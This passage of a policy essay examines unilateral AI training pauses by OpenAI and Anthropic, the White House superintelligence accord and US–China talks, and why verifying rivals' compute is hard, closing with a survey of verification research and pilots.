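The accounts of OpenAI's pauses rely on OpenAI's own statements. Outsiders could see the damage its agents had done, but could not tell whether its chips were training a model the following week.

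Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The one piece of supporting evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 as it prepared to sell shares to the public, which disclosed a delay of "more than a month". Even without any inspection, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus.

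A monitor on Anthropic's clusters could have given better evidence by confirming that no run of the expected size began in November. Even that would have left some doubt about whether the company had slowed down, because it could have used the freed chips for other research.

It is also hard to tell whether rivals slowed in response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same month OpenAI paused, and two more models on November 9, during its own delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article about Amodei's proposals, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18. This doesn't look like a general slowdown, but companies release models after training them, so one can infer little from these releases about how much training anyone was doing at the time. A rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's delay would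 have had the same difficulty judging how much others were training.

### What a company will give up alone

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for longer earlier in the year, from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. But the company was withholding a finished model from customers, and could still use what it had learned to build the next one.

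These decisions count against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody gives up anything without assurance, but they are small. In November, Anthropic announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

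Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, thinks the right delay is 60 to 90 days, four to six times the 14 days his company has adopted on its own. This gap is perhaps the clearest sign that rivalry limits what a company will do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, a 14-day delay per generation would add 12 weeks in total, while 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

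There are other explanations for the gap. Anthropic describes its rule as a first step and may lengthen it, and a proposal to Congress places no burden on the company unless it passes. A law would provide assurance and could also punish a company that did not wait. Compute records alone could not show that Anthropic was keeping its rule, because the company exempts safety research, and a model uses the same chips for safety work as for capability work.

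OpenAI has been more explicit about the lack of assurance. In a November 30 essay, it said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It proposed that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. Shared standards are meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind less careful ones, as Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) explains.

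However, perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested for those thresholds, would not give rivals much assurance. It shows how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the improvement from letting a model reason at length. 凤凰网 notes that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them on its own private code. Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, but rivals could at least count the chips.

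### The White House accord and the talks with China

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
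- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- work with an independent auditor or evaluator
- appoint a committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes any problems

An outsider could check that a company had hired an auditor and appointed a committee. But none of the four commitments limits compute or the pace of development, so a clean audit would not show that a company was holding back. The reports also go to the company's board, and rivals might not see them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, which would make companies' audits hard to compare.

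Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the accord is closest to the safety promises that Brundage and colleagues criticized in 2020, though it usefully adds an outside auditor.

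The United States and China have made even fewer commitments that either could check. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. In a November footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praises the hotline but does not mention whether the exchange had taken place.

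A hotline carries only what each government decides to report, and it doesn't limit what either government does. It might still be useful if a real agreement followed. In Gan's model, false alarms make deterrence harder to sustain, and using the hotline to explain a strange event could keep some false alarms from restarting a race.

### Distrust of rivals and the wish to lead

People who oppose slowing down AI development often mention their rivals, but some doubt that those rivals would slow down too, while others want to lead. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether proof that the rival had stopped would change the speaker's mind.

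In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. Proof that China had stopped would address only the first reason. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say directly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone, and presumes he would say no.

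Amodei's more modest proposal, to slow down without stopping, depends more on assurance. It also depends on the United States staying ahead of China during the slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to protect that lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and guarding models better against theft.

Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins, which implies that T is high. If he believes this, proof of Chinese restraint might make racing more attractive, because the United States would be surer of winning. The accord he signed is consistent with this view because it lets the companies set the pace. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, likewise praised the accord for giving people more confidence that each company's technology "will work as intended", which concerns reliability, not speed.

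Chinese officials have reason to suspect that pacing would preserve an American lead. The newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The Soviet Union had a similar reason to dislike a missile freeze in 1964, when it was far behind. Inspections could show China that American companies were obeying a limit, but would not make the limit fair.

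Checks on compute would not address two other objections, which are unrelated to foreign rivals. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that regulating frontier developers would let the largest companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop AI.

Public statements are imperfect evidence of motives, because a company that wants to race can blame its competitors, and one about to sell shares has reason to look responsible. Even so, the companies' behavior fits an assurance problem better than the governments' does. OpenAI and Anthropic have each accepted some delay on their own and asked for rules that would also bind their competitors. Trump and the Chinese state press have mostly talked about who will be ahead.

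### Who is paying for verification

If missing assurance holds the companies back, they have an obvious interest in the tools that would supply it. The effort so far is small. In May 2026, two AI safety organizations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of the meeting, lists several sources of support:

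- The organizers offered small research grants with quick decisions.
- Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, was running an incubator for people who want to found or join organizations in the field.
- The Institute for Progress, a think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal, and help with finding a team and further funding.
- RAND and the companies Amodo and Lucid Computing were hiring people to build prototypes.

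*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot system that repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to check what the chips did. Lucid runs a test site with H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Most designs for checking compute still lack this kind of adversarial test, though a few racks are much smaller than a cluster of 200,000 chips.

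The most advanced work may not address the claims that matter most for a race. Participants at the May workshop paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running. Current methods can probably do this, and it has commercial uses, since a customer may want to know that a company is running the model that evaluators tested. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype. Proving how much computation a training run used, which a compute threshold would require, was a topic for future research. Many of the methods were not ready for large-scale use.

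Engineers also don't know exactly what to build. Amodo gives examples of claims that developers might need to prove, such as that certain chips are doing only inference, or that a training run is using agreed code and data. Some tools can verify only one such claim, so the company asks developers and governments which claims to prioritize. The signatories of the July letter had asked Washington for tools to pace AI but not specified what those tools should prove.

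None of these arrangements yet lets one rival check another's claim about compute. METR examines Anthropic as a third party, the auditors under the White House accord report to the companies that hired them, and the pilot projects at Amodo and Lucid are testing equipment. Governments therefore still have no example from AI that they could study to learn whether such checks change a rival's behavior.
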